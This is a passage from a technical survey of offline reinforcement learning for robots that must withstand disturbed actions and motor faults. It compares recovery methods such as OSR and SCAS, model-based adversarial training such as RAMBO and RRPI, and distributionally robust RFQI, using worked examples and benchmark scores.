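A log can contain both good and bad next states. For example, a robot may have stumbled many times in the recorded data, falling half the time and regaining its gait the other half. OSR's recovery loss treats both outcomes as equally good, and only the separate Q-value term favours regaining the gait.

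*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) introduces SCAS, which includes value in the destination itself. It reweights the recorded next states by

$$P^*(s'\mid s)\;\propto\;P_{\mathcal D}(s'\mid s)\,e^{\kappa V(s')},$$

where $P_{\mathcal D}$ is the distribution of next states in the log and $\kappa$ controls how much value matters. If a fall has a value of 2, a regained gait has a value of 10 and $\kappa = 0.5$, the weight on the regained gait rises from 50% to 98%. Next states that the log lacks keep a weight of zero, however valuable the critic thinks they are.

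SCAS then perturbs the starting state and trains the policy so that a one-step forward model $M(s'\mid\hat s,\pi(\hat s))$ predicts these preferred next states. In the joint example, the model predicts that an action $a$ from 0.1 leads to $0.1+a$, so training moves the policy towards the correct action of 0.5. This avoids OSR's wrong labels, provided the forward model is accurate at the perturbed state.

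The same training also discourages unfamiliar intended actions. At an unperturbed state, if only one action leads to a recorded next state, the policy must choose the recorded action to get there. SCAS therefore doesn't need the extra CQL penalty that OSR and an older forward-model method, State Deviation Correction (SDC), use for this purpose. Like the earlier offline constraints, this training constrains only the intended action.

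### How well disturbed robots recovered

Jiang and colleagues tested policies trained on medium-expert data by making each robot take 5, 10 or 20 random actions, to imitate a knock, and then letting the policy continue. The table shows scores without a disturbance and with 20 random actions.

| Robot | CQL | SDC | RORL | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 62.4 → 42.1 | 101.3 → 83.3 | 107.8 → 55.6 | 94.7 → 91.7 |
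| Walker2d | 98.7 → 52.0 | 105.3 → 95.6 | 121.2 → 66.5 | 114.3 → 110.1 |
| Hopper | 111.0 → 54.4 | 112.9 → 89.2 | 112.7 → 46.5 | 113.1 → 106.1 |

(The paper's comparison with RORL appears to swap the labels for Walker2d and Hopper, and the table corrects this using the paper's main results.)

OSR loses between 3% and 6% of its score, while CQL loses between a third and a half. RORL, the smoothing method from the previous section, performs well under the shortest disturbance. It still scores 103.8 on HalfCheetah after 5 random actions, compared with 94.1 for OSR, but it falls far behind OSR after 20 random actions.

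Jiang and colleagues describe the random actions as Gaussian noise with a magnitude of 0.001, which is puzzlingly small for a robot whose torques range from −1 to 1. Adding this noise to the policy's actions would hardly affect the robot. The results fit better if the noise *replaced* the policy's actions. The motors would then have been practically off for up to 20 steps, which is more like a brief power cut than a violent jerk.

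It is also unclear how much the inverse model contributes. On undisturbed HalfCheetah, CQL with plain behaviour cloning at noisy states scored 91.8, compared with 94.7 for OSR and 62.4 for CQL alone. Jiang and colleagues didn't report the cloning version's scores under disturbance, so plain behaviour cloning may account for much of the recovery.

Two of their other tests did not alter the actions. In one, they changed the starting state, using a generative model to produce realistic states that were not in the log. OSR recovered from 70% of these on HalfCheetah, 89% on Hopper and 32% on Walker2d, while CQL recovered from 34%, 39% and 13%. In the other, they attacked the sensor readings of policies trained on medium data. With ten critics each, OSR averaged 64.0 and RORL 60.2 over three robots and three attacks, a much smaller difference than in the action test.

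SCAS's perturbation test also disturbs the executed action, by adding Gaussian noise of magnitude 0.5 for up to 40 steps. This noise is large for a torque limited to 1, though its direction changes from step to step. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* reports improved robustness but shows the results only as curves. A separate maze test instead changes the starting position, placing the agent in a region whose data the researchers had removed.

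### Three things to keep near the data

Offline methods differ in what they keep close to the logged data. BCQ and TD3+BC keep the *intended* action close to the recorded actions. Relabelling the log for a known motor fault, as described two sections ago, does the same for the *executed* action. Recovery methods keep the *next state* close to the recorded states, and may choose an unrecorded action if it leads to a familiar state.

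*State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hepburn, Jin and Montana, 2024) analyses the third option, using a method that allows any action that leads to a recorded state. In a deterministic environment, they prove that the resulting policy is never worse than one restricted to recorded state-action pairs. The method also needs less data, because the log must contain every state but not every action in every state. For example, a grid with 100 cells and four moves requires 100 recorded states instead of 400 state-action pairs. The proof assumes that the learner knows which states it can reach from each state.

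Suppose the log always contains a torque of 0.6 in some state, and the motor delivers 70% of its command:

| Kept near the data | What the learner must know | First intended torque | First executed torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action | The recorded actions | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Executed action | The recorded actions and the fault | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Next state | The recorded states and the one-step physics | 0.60 | 0.42 |

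The first and third rows start out the same because a model of the healthy robot predicts that 0.6 leads to the recorded next state. They differ one step later because the weak motor leaves the robot short of its expected posture, and a recovery policy responds by commanding more torque.

OSR and SCAS both treat the intended action as if the robot will execute it. A designer could instead train the policy to keep the next state familiar under the worst perturbation in $\mathcal U$, by minimising

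$$\max_{\nu\in\mathcal U}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(P^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\Big\|\,M\big(\cdot\mid s,\nu(s,\pi(s))\big)\Big).$$

But this requires the model to predict the results of executed actions missing from the log, which is the original problem. Without such a term, recovery training teaches the policy only what to do after the damage. In the earlier gait example, a jerk during the fast gait made the robot fall. Training a policy to recover would not make it favour the steady gait unless its critic's value estimates already reflected that danger.

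### Can the robot get back in one step?

Both methods train the policy to return to a recorded next state in a single step, which is often physically impossible. HalfCheetah's state has 17 readings, but its six motors can move the next state in at most six independent directions. From a displaced posture, the robot usually can't reach the exact next state in the log, and the best available action only reduces the gap. OSR's theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that every next state can be reached from any state.

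*Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) presents PARS, an imitation learning method that gives the robot more time to return to the demonstrated behavior. It applies to policies that plan 20 steps at once. PARS perturbs the robot's joint and gripper readings, then trains only the last 10 planned steps to match the demonstration. The perturbed example sets no target for the first 10 steps, so the policy can use them to return. Ordinary noise augmentation keeps the original target for all 20 steps.

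Park and Lee tested six policy types on 51 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 100 demonstrations per task. PARS raised the average success rate of a transformer policy from 57.4% to 67.7%, while ordinary augmentation raised it to 59.3%. For a diffusion policy, PARS raised the rate from 47.6% to 56.0%, while ordinary augmentation lowered it to 46.2%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they report PARS at its best setting for each task. With 50 test episodes per task, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best of several settings can look better by chance.

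In these tests the robot drifted off course through its own errors, and nobody disturbed its actions. When Park and Lee started PARS policies from such off-course states, the planned motion ended closer to the demonstrations for four of the six policy types. For the two diffusion-based types, the planned motion still moved away, though less than before. They note that larger deviations may need more than 10 free steps.

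How far a policy can recover depends on which states the data covers. Jiang and colleagues report that OSR failed to recover a Walker2d robot after 100 random actions, and attribute such failures to a lack of information about states that far from the data. *FlowDPG* (2026) found a similar pattern on a real robot that places pods in a case, though its tests disturbed the objects rather than the robot's actions. The offline policy performed reasonably well when someone undid a completed stage, because the scene then looked like the start of that stage. It performed worst when someone reshuffled the tray while the arm was reaching, which never happened in the demonstrations.

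### When the fault does not go away

Recovery also requires enough time without further disturbance. If a robot needs 20 undisturbed steps to regain its gait, it has only a 12% chance of getting them in a PR-MDP with $\alpha = 0.1$.

A worn motor is a harder case, because it also weakens the recovery action. Let $e$ be a joint's deviation from the recorded gait, which needs a torque of 0.6 at every step, and suppose the deviation grows by 20% per step if nothing corrects it:

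$$e_{t+1} = 1.2\,e_t + (\tilde a_t - 0.6).$$

A policy that has learned the healthy robot's physics intends $0.6-1.2\,e_t$, which removes the deviation from a single bad action in one step. If the motor delivers only 70% of each command, the equation becomes $e_{t+1} = 0.36\,e_t - 0.18$, and the deviation settles at about −0.28. At that point the policy intends 0.94, so the joint receives 0.66. With the same weak motor, a policy that always intends 0.6 would reach a deviation of −4.7 after ten steps.

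So a recovery policy can partly compensate for a fault it has no information about. But the robot never returns to the recorded gait, and the policy has to keep responding correctly in states that stay away from the data. If these numbers were in the units of a robot's readings, −0.28 would be 56 standard deviations of the largest noise in Jiang and colleagues' main experiments. Torque limits also restrict the compensation. At 50% strength, the policy would have to command 1.5 to hold the joint steady, but commands are capped at 1, so the deviation grows until the robot falls.

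The action tests of OSR and SCAS don't address this case. Apart from the 100-step knock that OSR failed to handle, their disturbances last at most 40 steps, or 4% of a 1,000-step episode, whereas the motor faults that Ayabe and colleagues simulated last for the whole episode. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that offline policies should learn to use memory and feedback during deployment to correct themselves in unfamiliar states. Memory would also let a policy estimate a weak motor's strength, as the fifth section explained.

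## Can a learned model replace the simulator?

Minimax training needs a simulator because the agent and the adversary both try actions whose results are not yet known. An offline learner can instead fit a dynamics model to the log, typically a neural network that predicts the reward and next state from the current state and executed action. The learner could then run an action adversary inside this model.

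### An action adversary inside a learned model

The training would combine Action-Robust DDPG with the usual way of learning from a model:

1. Train several networks on the log from different random starting points. Each outputs a normal distribution over the reward and next state, and training raises the probability of the recorded outcomes.
2. Start from a recorded state. The agent picks an intended action, the adversary disturbs it, and a network predicts the result of the executed action.
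3. Continue from the predicted state for a number of steps. This imagined trajectory is called a rollout.
4. Update the agent, the adversary and the critic on a mixture of recorded and imagined transitions.

A model can generate states that the log lacks, which a critic alone cannot do. In the fourth section's gait example, the log did not contain the posture that follows a jerk, so no update started from it. A model can generate that posture, and the critic can then learn from the steps that follow. Predicting a single step can also be easier than predicting a long-term value. Torques of 0.60 and 0.55 may put the foot in positions only millimetres apart after one step, even if the robot later trips in only one case.

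The adversary can choose actions that are missing from the model's training data, so the model has to extrapolate. In the third section's five-action illustration, a straight line fitted to the recorded rewards (0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0) predicts 1.1 for the missing action 4. Under this model, the worst case for intending 3 would be 0.7, so the learner would intend 3, even in the world where action 4 breaks the machine. A more flexible model would extrapolate differently, but nobody could tell from the log which extrapolation is right.

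Errors also grow during a rollout. Suppose each prediction adds an error of $e$ to the state, and any existing error grows by a factor $K$ per step. After $H$ steps the total is

$$e\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{H-1}).$$

With $e = 0.01$ and 50 steps, the total error is 0.5 for $K = 1$ and 11.6 for $K = 1.1$. The model's error on a disturbed action can be much larger than 0.01. If the model misjudges one jerk by 0.5, that error alone grows to 3.4 after 20 steps at $K = 1.1$.

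*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth on HalfCheetah. With an ordinary network, the predicted states diverged after about 10 steps. Layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed size, kept them bounded for hundreds of steps. It limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, which prevents divergence but doesn't make the predictions correct.

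In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) ran an adversary inside a learned model. The adversary shifts each predicted next state, within a small radius, towards where the critic's value estimate is lowest. The robot replans at every step using these pessimistic predictions. On Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, this planner did worse than the original policy until they ended each rollout where the networks' predictions differed by more than a threshold. On Hopper, the model's errors grew rapidly in rollouts of more than 70 steps, so they used 40-step rollouts. They had trained these models online, so a model limited to a fixed log could fail sooner.

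With the threshold in place, the planner lost less performance than the original policy when Hopper's mass and friction or Reacher's damping and gear ratio changed. The gear ratio sets the motor's strength, so changing it amounts to perturbing the actions, although the adversary never perturbed them directly. On Reacher, planning without an adversary produced a substantial part of the gain. The method is also slow. Even with 20-step rollouts, one decision for Hopper took 90 milliseconds on a fast graphics processor, while Hopper's control step lasts 8 milliseconds.

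Ending rollouts as soon as the networks' predictions disagree conflicts with the purpose of an action adversary. In a PR-MDP with $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary first takes over after about ten steps on average. If the log contains no jerks and the networks' predictions of the result disagree, the rollout ends at that step. The critic must then estimate the jerk's value by extrapolation, as it would without a model.

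### RAMBO's adversarial model

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, made the model itself the adversary. Their method, RAMBO, looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\hat T\in\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}} V^\pi_{\hat T}, \qquad \mathcal M_{\mathcal D} = \Big\{\hat T:\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat T_{\text{MLE}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)^2\big]\le\xi\Big\}.$$

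Here $V^\pi_{\hat T}$ is the policy's expected return in model $\hat T$, and $\hat T_{\text{MLE}}$ is the model that fits the log best. TV is the total variation distance between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The set $\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}$ contains every model that agrees with the best fit on recorded state-action pairs, to within a small tolerance $\xi$.

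The constraint doesn't apply to unrecorded pairs, so the adversary can make their outcomes arbitrarily bad, and the policy learns to avoid them. The constraint is also an average, so if a stumble makes up 0.1% of the log, the adversary can completely change its outcome while using only 0.001 of the allowance. This matters for robustness because records of stumbles are rare and valuable.

In theory, the true physics lies in $\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}$ with high probability, which makes the worst-case value a lower bound on the policy's real return. The resulting policy is also approximately as good as any policy that the data cover. The practical algorithm replaces the constraint with a weighted loss for the model:

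$$\mathcal L = \lambda\,V^\pi_{\hat T} - \mathbb E_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log \hat T(s',r\mid s,a)\big].$$

The second term fits the log, and the first lowers the policy's value. Rigter and colleagues compute the gradient of the first term from imagined transitions:

$$\nabla V^\pi_{\hat T} = \mathbb E\Big[\big(r+\gamma V^\pi_{\hat T}(s')-Q^\pi_{\hat T}(s,a)\big)\,\nabla\log\hat T(s',r\mid s,a)\Big].$$

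Suppose the critic's estimate for an action is 10, and the model samples an outcome worth 4. The bracketed term is −6, so a step that lowers the value makes this outcome more probable. The second term pulls the model back toward the logged outcomes where the log contains better ones for the same action.

RAMBO first fits the model in the ordinary way. It then repeatedly generates rollouts of two or five steps from recorded states, updates the policy with SAC on recorded and generated data, and updates the model with the loss above. The table gives average D4RL scores for three walking robots and for a four-legged robot navigating mazes. MOReL is an older method that penalises actions for which its learned models' predictions differ.

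| Method | 12 walking datasets | 6 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 68.9 | 11.2 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen without the simulator | 65.5 | 6.3 |
| RAMBO without the adversary | 57.9 | 7.6 |
| MOReL | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| CQL | 64.0 | 50.6 |
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 27.3 |

The adversary adds 11 points on the walking tasks. But the scores in the first row use the best of three settings for each dataset, one of which switches the adversary off. RAMBO is also weak on narrow, high-quality data, scoring 68.3 on medium-expert Walker2d data compared with 110.1 for TD3+BC. These evaluations did not disturb the robots' actions.

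*MICRO* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested RAMBO under changed gravity and friction and under attacks on the sensor readings, but not under disturbed actions. The paper's method keeps the model fixed and lowers the value of an imagined transition according to the worst next state that any network predicts. This method was more robust than RAMBO to changed physics and to most attacks on the readings, though RAMBO did better on Walker2d under large attacks that used the critic to choose harmful readings. It needed 13 hours of computation on average, compared with 36 for RAMBO.

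### Unknown physics versus disturbed actions

RAMBO's adversary exploits the learner's uncertainty about the environment's dynamics, whereas an action adversary would remain a threat even if the learner had a perfect model of them. The five-action illustration shows the difference. Suppose the designer knows that no reward is below −5.

| What the adversary controls | Estimated worst case of intending 2 | Estimated worst case of intending 3 | Learner's choice |
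|---|---|---|---|
| The unknown reward of action 4 (as in RAMBO) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3 |
| The disturbance, in the straight-line model | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Both | 0.6 | −5 | 2 |

For simplicity, the table uses the recorded rewards wherever they exist. In the first row, the adversary can make action 4 terrible, but the learner never intends action 4, so this doesn't affect its choice. In the second row, the adversary can change action 3 to action 4, but the model predicts a good result. Only the last learner accounts for the possibility that a disturbance might break the machine.

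More data also weakens RAMBO's adversary but not the other one. As the log covers more of the physics, the models that fit it become more alike, so RAMBO's adversary has less to exploit. A weak motor is just as weak however much data the log contains. With complete data, RAMBO would therefore train an ordinary policy with no special protection against motor faults.

An action-robust version would need both adversaries:

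$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal U}\;\min_{\hat T\in\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}} V^{\pi,\nu}_{\hat T}.$$

This is the double pessimism of Blanchet and colleagues, with disturbed actions as the second source of uncertainty. Its guarantee holds if the true physics is in $\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}$, but it can't replace missing records. In the gait example, a learner with no jerks in its log would still choose the fast gait over the safer steady one, just as it would with a pessimistic critic.

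Few researchers seem to have worked on this combination. The 2024 tests by Ayabe and colleagues covered only methods without a dynamics model, and their later adversarial training used the actual simulator.

### Worst cases over an ensemble

*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler model adversary. Its uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ is an ensemble of networks trained once on the log. For each state-action pair, the critic's target uses the network whose predicted next state has the lowest value. If five networks predict next states worth 9, 10, 10, 11 and 4, the target uses 4.

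Solving the full max-min problem would require finding the worst model accurately before every policy update. Robust Regularized Policy Iteration (RRPI) instead solves a sequence of easier problems with the surrogate objective

$$\hat\eta(\pi,p,\mu) = \mathbb E_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha_{\text{KL}}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is the previous policy and $\alpha_{\text{KL}}$ sets the cost of departing from it. The best new policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha_{\text{KL}}}$. If $\mu$ chooses equally between actions worth 10 and 8, the better action's probability rises to 88% with $\alpha_{\text{KL}} = 1$, but only to 55% with $\alpha_{\text{KL}} = 10$.

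Lin and colleagues prove that if each update is solved exactly, the policy's worst-case return over $\mathcal P$ never decreases. Keeping the old policy incurs no penalty, so the best surrogate score is at least the old policy's worst-case return. The expected penalty is never negative, so the new policy's worst-case return is at least its surrogate score. The procedure also converges to an optimal robust policy. But the guarantee covers only the physics in $\mathcal P$, and if all the networks extrapolate wrongly in the same way, the worst case among them is wrong too.

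On 18 D4RL datasets, RRPI averaged 89.1, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, an earlier method that also plans pessimistically over several models, and 68.0 for RAMBO. Without the medium-replay Walker2d dataset, where RRPI scored 96.4 and PMDB 79.9, the averages of RRPI and PMDB differ by at most 0.1 points. On expert data, RRPI scored between 91 and 115 on the three robots, while RAMBO scored 79.3 on HalfCheetah, 50.0 on Hopper and 1.6 on Walker2d.

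Choosing a random network instead of the worst one lowered RRPI's scores on every dataset, by 1.2% on expert HalfCheetah data and by 71.9% on random Hopper data, so choosing the worst one clearly helps in training. RRPI's scores come from standard D4RL tests, without altered physics or disturbed actions. They therefore don't measure resilience under extreme changes in the transitions, though Lin and colleagues suggest that they point to better resilience.

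*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversary to generate training data. Its method, MORAL, trains an ensemble of 100 networks. After the agent picks an action, MORAL draws ten candidate next states from the ensemble, and the adversary continues from the one with the second-lowest value. If the candidates' values are normally distributed, the second-lowest is on average about 1.0 standard deviation below the mean, compared with 1.54 for the lowest. MORAL also subtracts a penalty from the reward where a network's own predicted distribution is wide.

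MORAL, using the same settings for every task, averaged 86.3 on 15 datasets, compared with 83.5 for PMDB. In an ablation on 12 of the datasets, the full method averaged 80.0, the version without the penalty 72.7, and the version without the adversary 32.7. The last figure may exaggerate the adversary's contribution, because a different implementation without an adversary might do much better. A version with a penalty but no adversary resembles MOPO, an older method, for which Cao and colleagues list an average of 36.2 and Ni and colleagues list 70.3 on the corresponding datasets.

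MORAL's second player chooses among possible results of the agent's intended action, so it never replaces the action itself. Cao and colleagues, too, report only evaluations without disturbances.

### The case for long rollouts without pessimism

Ni and colleagues question whether offline learning should assume the worst at all. They treat the unknown physics as a random variable and maximise the average return over the models that remain plausible given the data:

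$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{m\sim\mathbb P(m\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J(\pi,m)\big],$$

where $J(\pi,m)$ is the policy's return in model $m$. The policy has a memory, so it can work out during deployment which model fits its experience.

They illustrate this with a choice between two slot-machine arms over 100 rounds. The log contains only the first arm, which pays 1 unit 50% of the time. A sufficiently pessimistic learner always plays that arm. A Bayesian learner tries the second arm and then commits to the better one. Suppose ten tries are enough to decide. If the second arm pays 90% of the time, the Bayesian learner averages 0.90 per round, compared with 0.50 for the pessimistic learner. If it pays 10% of the time, the Bayesian learner averages 0.46, slightly less than the pessimistic learner's 0.50.

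Without pessimism, something else has to prevent overestimated values. Ni and colleagues use long rollouts, whose targets have the form

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q(\hat h_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H}),$$

where $\hat h$ is the imagined history and the hats mark imagined quantities. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 100 in the final Q-value raises the target by 95 after 5 steps, 37 after 100 steps and 0.7 after 500. The target depends increasingly on predicted rewards, which Ni and colleagues found to be less biased than the critic as long as the model stays reliable.

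Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 networks with layer normalisation and uses one network throughout each rollout. It ends a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Disagreement tracked the accumulated error well on medium-expert HalfCheetah data, with a rank correlation of 0.80. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold so that 10% of the log exceeded it, NEUBAY's average on 12 D4RL walking datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because it severely overestimated values.

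NEUBAY averaged 80.1, close to the 83.6 of the best pessimistic method in the comparison. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. On medium Hopper data it scored 54.2, and adding a penalty for disagreement raised this to 105.8. But strong penalties lowered the average across the walking tasks, so the evidence favours adjusting pessimism to the data over removing it everywhere.

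These benchmarks don't disturb the robots' actions either, and both parts of the argument weaken when an adversary does. NEUBAY relies on long rollouts, but an adversary can quickly make the models disagree, which ends the rollouts. Averaging over models also requires probabilities that may be impossible to estimate from the log. In the five-action illustration, intending 3 beats intending 2 on average over the two worlds only if the probability that action 4 breaks the machine is below about 1.8%. With no record of action 4, the estimate of this probability depends on the designer's prior assumptions or on how the networks happen to extrapolate. Trying action 4 could also destroy the machine, whereas trying a bad slot-machine arm loses only a few rewards.

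The Bayesian approach suits a motor fault that lasts for the whole episode. A designer could sample both a motor strength and a network at the start of each rollout, so that the policy learns to infer both. This would improve average performance over the assumed faults but would not guarantee worst-case performance.

### When a model can stand in for the simulator

If a designer knows the equations of motion and only a few constants are missing, a log of ordinary actions can be enough to predict unusual ones. Suppose a joint's velocity changes at each step by

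$$\Delta v = g\,\tilde a - f\,v + \text{noise},$$

where the motor gain $g$ and friction $f$ are unknown. Suppose also that 10,000 records have torques with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that torque and velocity vary independently, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. At the mean velocity, the predicted effect of a torque of −1 then has a standard error of

$$0.1\sqrt{\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big(1+\frac{1.6^2}{0.1^2}\Big)} \approx 0.016,$$

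even though that torque is 16 standard deviations from the mean. The equation also lets the learner combine records from every state. An expert that uses only one torque in each state still uses many different torques over a stride.

The log must still contain enough information to estimate each constant separately. If the expert always applies a torque of $-2v$, the records determine only the sum $2g+f$. A gain of 1 with a friction of 0.5 then fits as well as a gain of 0.5 with a friction of 1.5. With the motor at 70% strength, however, the joint would lose $1.9v$ in a step under the first pair and $2.2v$ under the second. A little variation in the expert's torques at a given velocity would be enough to tell the two pairs apart.

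When the equations are unknown, learned networks are a more reasonable substitute for the simulator if disturbances are small and the log already contains varied actions, as might be the case with an NR-MDP and medium-replay data. A designer can run the adversary inside the learned model and count how often the networks disagree more than they do on recorded data. Frequent disagreement is a reason to distrust the result, but the model can still be wrong when disagreement is rare.

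Even when the physics is known, the log can leave undetermined a constant that matters for safety. A foot slips when the sideways force on it exceeds the friction coefficient times the downward force. If the ratio of sideways to downward force never exceeds 0.4 in the log and the foot never slips, the coefficient could be 0.4 or 0.9. A disturbance that raises the ratio to 0.6 would cause a slip if the coefficient is 0.4 but not if it is 0.9. A designer who wants protection against the worst case should therefore set the simulator's coefficient to 0.4.

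## Can a worst case over transitions stand in for a worst case over actions?

A learner that can't predict where a disturbed action leads can instead prepare for changes in where its intended action leads. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning does this by looking for the policy with the best worst-case return over a set of transition probabilities. Some of its algorithms need only a fixed dataset and come with guarantees. A PR-MDP is a special case of a robust MDP, so these algorithms might already solve the offline problem for sudden pushes, but whether they do depends on which transitions the set contains.

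### The uncertainty set of a PR-MDP

When an adversary replaces the intended action $a$ with $b$ with probability $\alpha$, the robot behaves as if $a$ itself had these transitions and this reward:

$$P_b(s'\mid s,a) = (1-\alpha)P(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha P(s'\mid s,b), \qquad r_b(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,r(s,a)+\alpha\,r(s,b).$$

Tessler and colleagues obtain the uncertainty set by letting $b$ range over all actions and random mixtures of them. The proof is short because an adversary that picks $b$ has the same power as one that picks the resulting transitions and reward directly.

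They write the transitions and the rewards as two separate sets, but the same $b$ has to determine both. Otherwise the adversary could combine the low reward of one bad action with the fall caused by another. Most distributionally robust methods let only the transitions vary, so they leave out any reward the robot loses when the disturbance happens.

Suppose a robot walks along a ledge with a wall on one side and a drop on the other. It can be by the wall, at the edge or fallen, and each action moves it one place outward, one place inward or not at all. It earns 1 per step by the wall, 1.2 at the edge, where the path is smoother, and nothing after a fall, because it can't get up. Actions are deterministic, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Rewards depend only on the robot's current position, so a set that varies only the transitions can still capture every effect of a changed action.

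Without disturbances, staying at the edge is worth 12 and staying by the wall 10. The worst replacement is always a step outward. At the edge it makes the robot fall, which lowers the value of staying there to $1.2/(1-0.81) \approx 6.3$. By the wall it only moves the robot to the edge, and the robot then tries to step back:

$$V_{\text{wall}} = 1 + 0.9\,(0.9\,V_{\text{wall}} + 0.1\,V_{\text{edge}}), \qquad V_{\text{edge}} = 1.2 + 0.9\,(0.9\,V_{\text{wall}} + 0.1\times 0).$$

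The solutions are about 9.5 and 8.9, so the robust policy stays by the wall.

To build this set, a learner needs $P(\cdot\mid s,b)$ for every replacement $b$. If the log contains no outward steps, the learner can't build it, so the equivalence doesn't solve the original problem. Robust partial coverage doesn't help, because it counts intended actions. Offline algorithms therefore use a different set, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the *intended* action's transitions. They can estimate those transitions from ordinary records, but the distance has to match how much a disturbed action can change them.

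### Robust Fitted Q-Iteration

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, measure distance by total variation, or how much probability has to move. Their algorithm, Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), approximates the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P:\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P^o)\le\rho}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s')=\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

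where $P^o$ is the nominal distribution, the one that produced the data, and $\rho$ is the radius of the set.

The log contains no samples from the other distributions in the set. Panaganti and colleagues get around this by assuming a fail state, such as a collapsed robot that can't get up, where all rewards are zero. The worst distribution then takes probability $\rho$ away from the best next states and gives it to the fail state. They can rewrite the minimum using only nominal transitions:

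$$\max_{\eta}\Big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta-\mathbb E_{s'\sim P^o}\big[\max(\eta-V(s'),0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2, and $\rho$ is 0.3. Moving a probability of 0.3 from the first outcome to a fall, which is worth 0, lowers the expected value to $0.5\times10+0.2\times4=5.8$. The formula also gives $7-0.2\times6=5.8$ at $\eta=10$.

Finding $\eta$ separately for every state-action pair would be impractical, so RFQI trains a network $g(s,a)$ to output it. Each round has two steps:

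1. Train $g$ to minimise the average of $\max(g(s,a)-V(s'),0)-(1-\rho)\,g(s,a)$ over the recorded transitions.
2. Fit the Q-function to the targets $r+\gamma\big[(1-\rho)\,g(s,a)-\max(g(s,a)-V(s'),0)\big]$.

If the next state is certain, the best $g(s,a)$ is $V(s')$, and the target becomes

$$r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,V(s').$$

This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.5$, the radius that worked best on two of the three test robots, the effective discount is 0.495. A reward ten steps ahead then has a weight of about 0.0009, compared with 0.90 in ordinary training. The simulated robots have deterministic physics, so an exactly trained RFQI would only be short-sighted. In practice the networks are inexact, and $g$ probably fits some differences between neighbouring records as if they were randomness. But the non-robust baseline used a discount of 0.99,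 so the comparison can't separate the effect of robustness from that of a shorter horizon.

### A fall from anywhere

Around a certain next state, the total variation set is the same as a *contamination set*, which contains every distribution of the form

$$(1-\rho)\,P^o(\cdot\mid s,a)+\rho\,q,$$

where $q$ can be any distribution over states. With $\rho=\alpha$, it includes everything a replaced action could do, whatever the unrecorded physics. It therefore gives a valid lower bound on a PR-MDP's worst case without any data on the replacement actions, provided the designer also allows for lost rewards.

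The set also includes outcomes that no action could cause. On the ledge, the adversary can drop the robot off the edge even when it is by the wall. The estimated value of staying by the wall is then $1/(1-0.81)\approx5.3$, while the value at the edge is still 6.3. The learner chooses the edge because, under this set, the robot is equally likely to fall from either place and the edge gives more reward. Enlarging the set would not change this choice. The guarantee of 6.3 is correct, but staying by the wall would guarantee 9.5.

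### What RFQI's guarantee and tests establish

Panaganti and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best robust policy is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^K}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\sqrt C\,(\sqrt{6\varepsilon_c}+\gamma\varepsilon_{\text{dual}})}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{16}{\rho(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\log(2|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, after $K$ rounds on $N$ transitions. The two $\varepsilon$ terms measure how well the function classes $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ can represent the Q-functions and $g$. The last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, but the constants are enormous. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\rho=0.5$ and a million transitions, it exceeds 100,000, although no return can be above 100 if rewards are at most 1.

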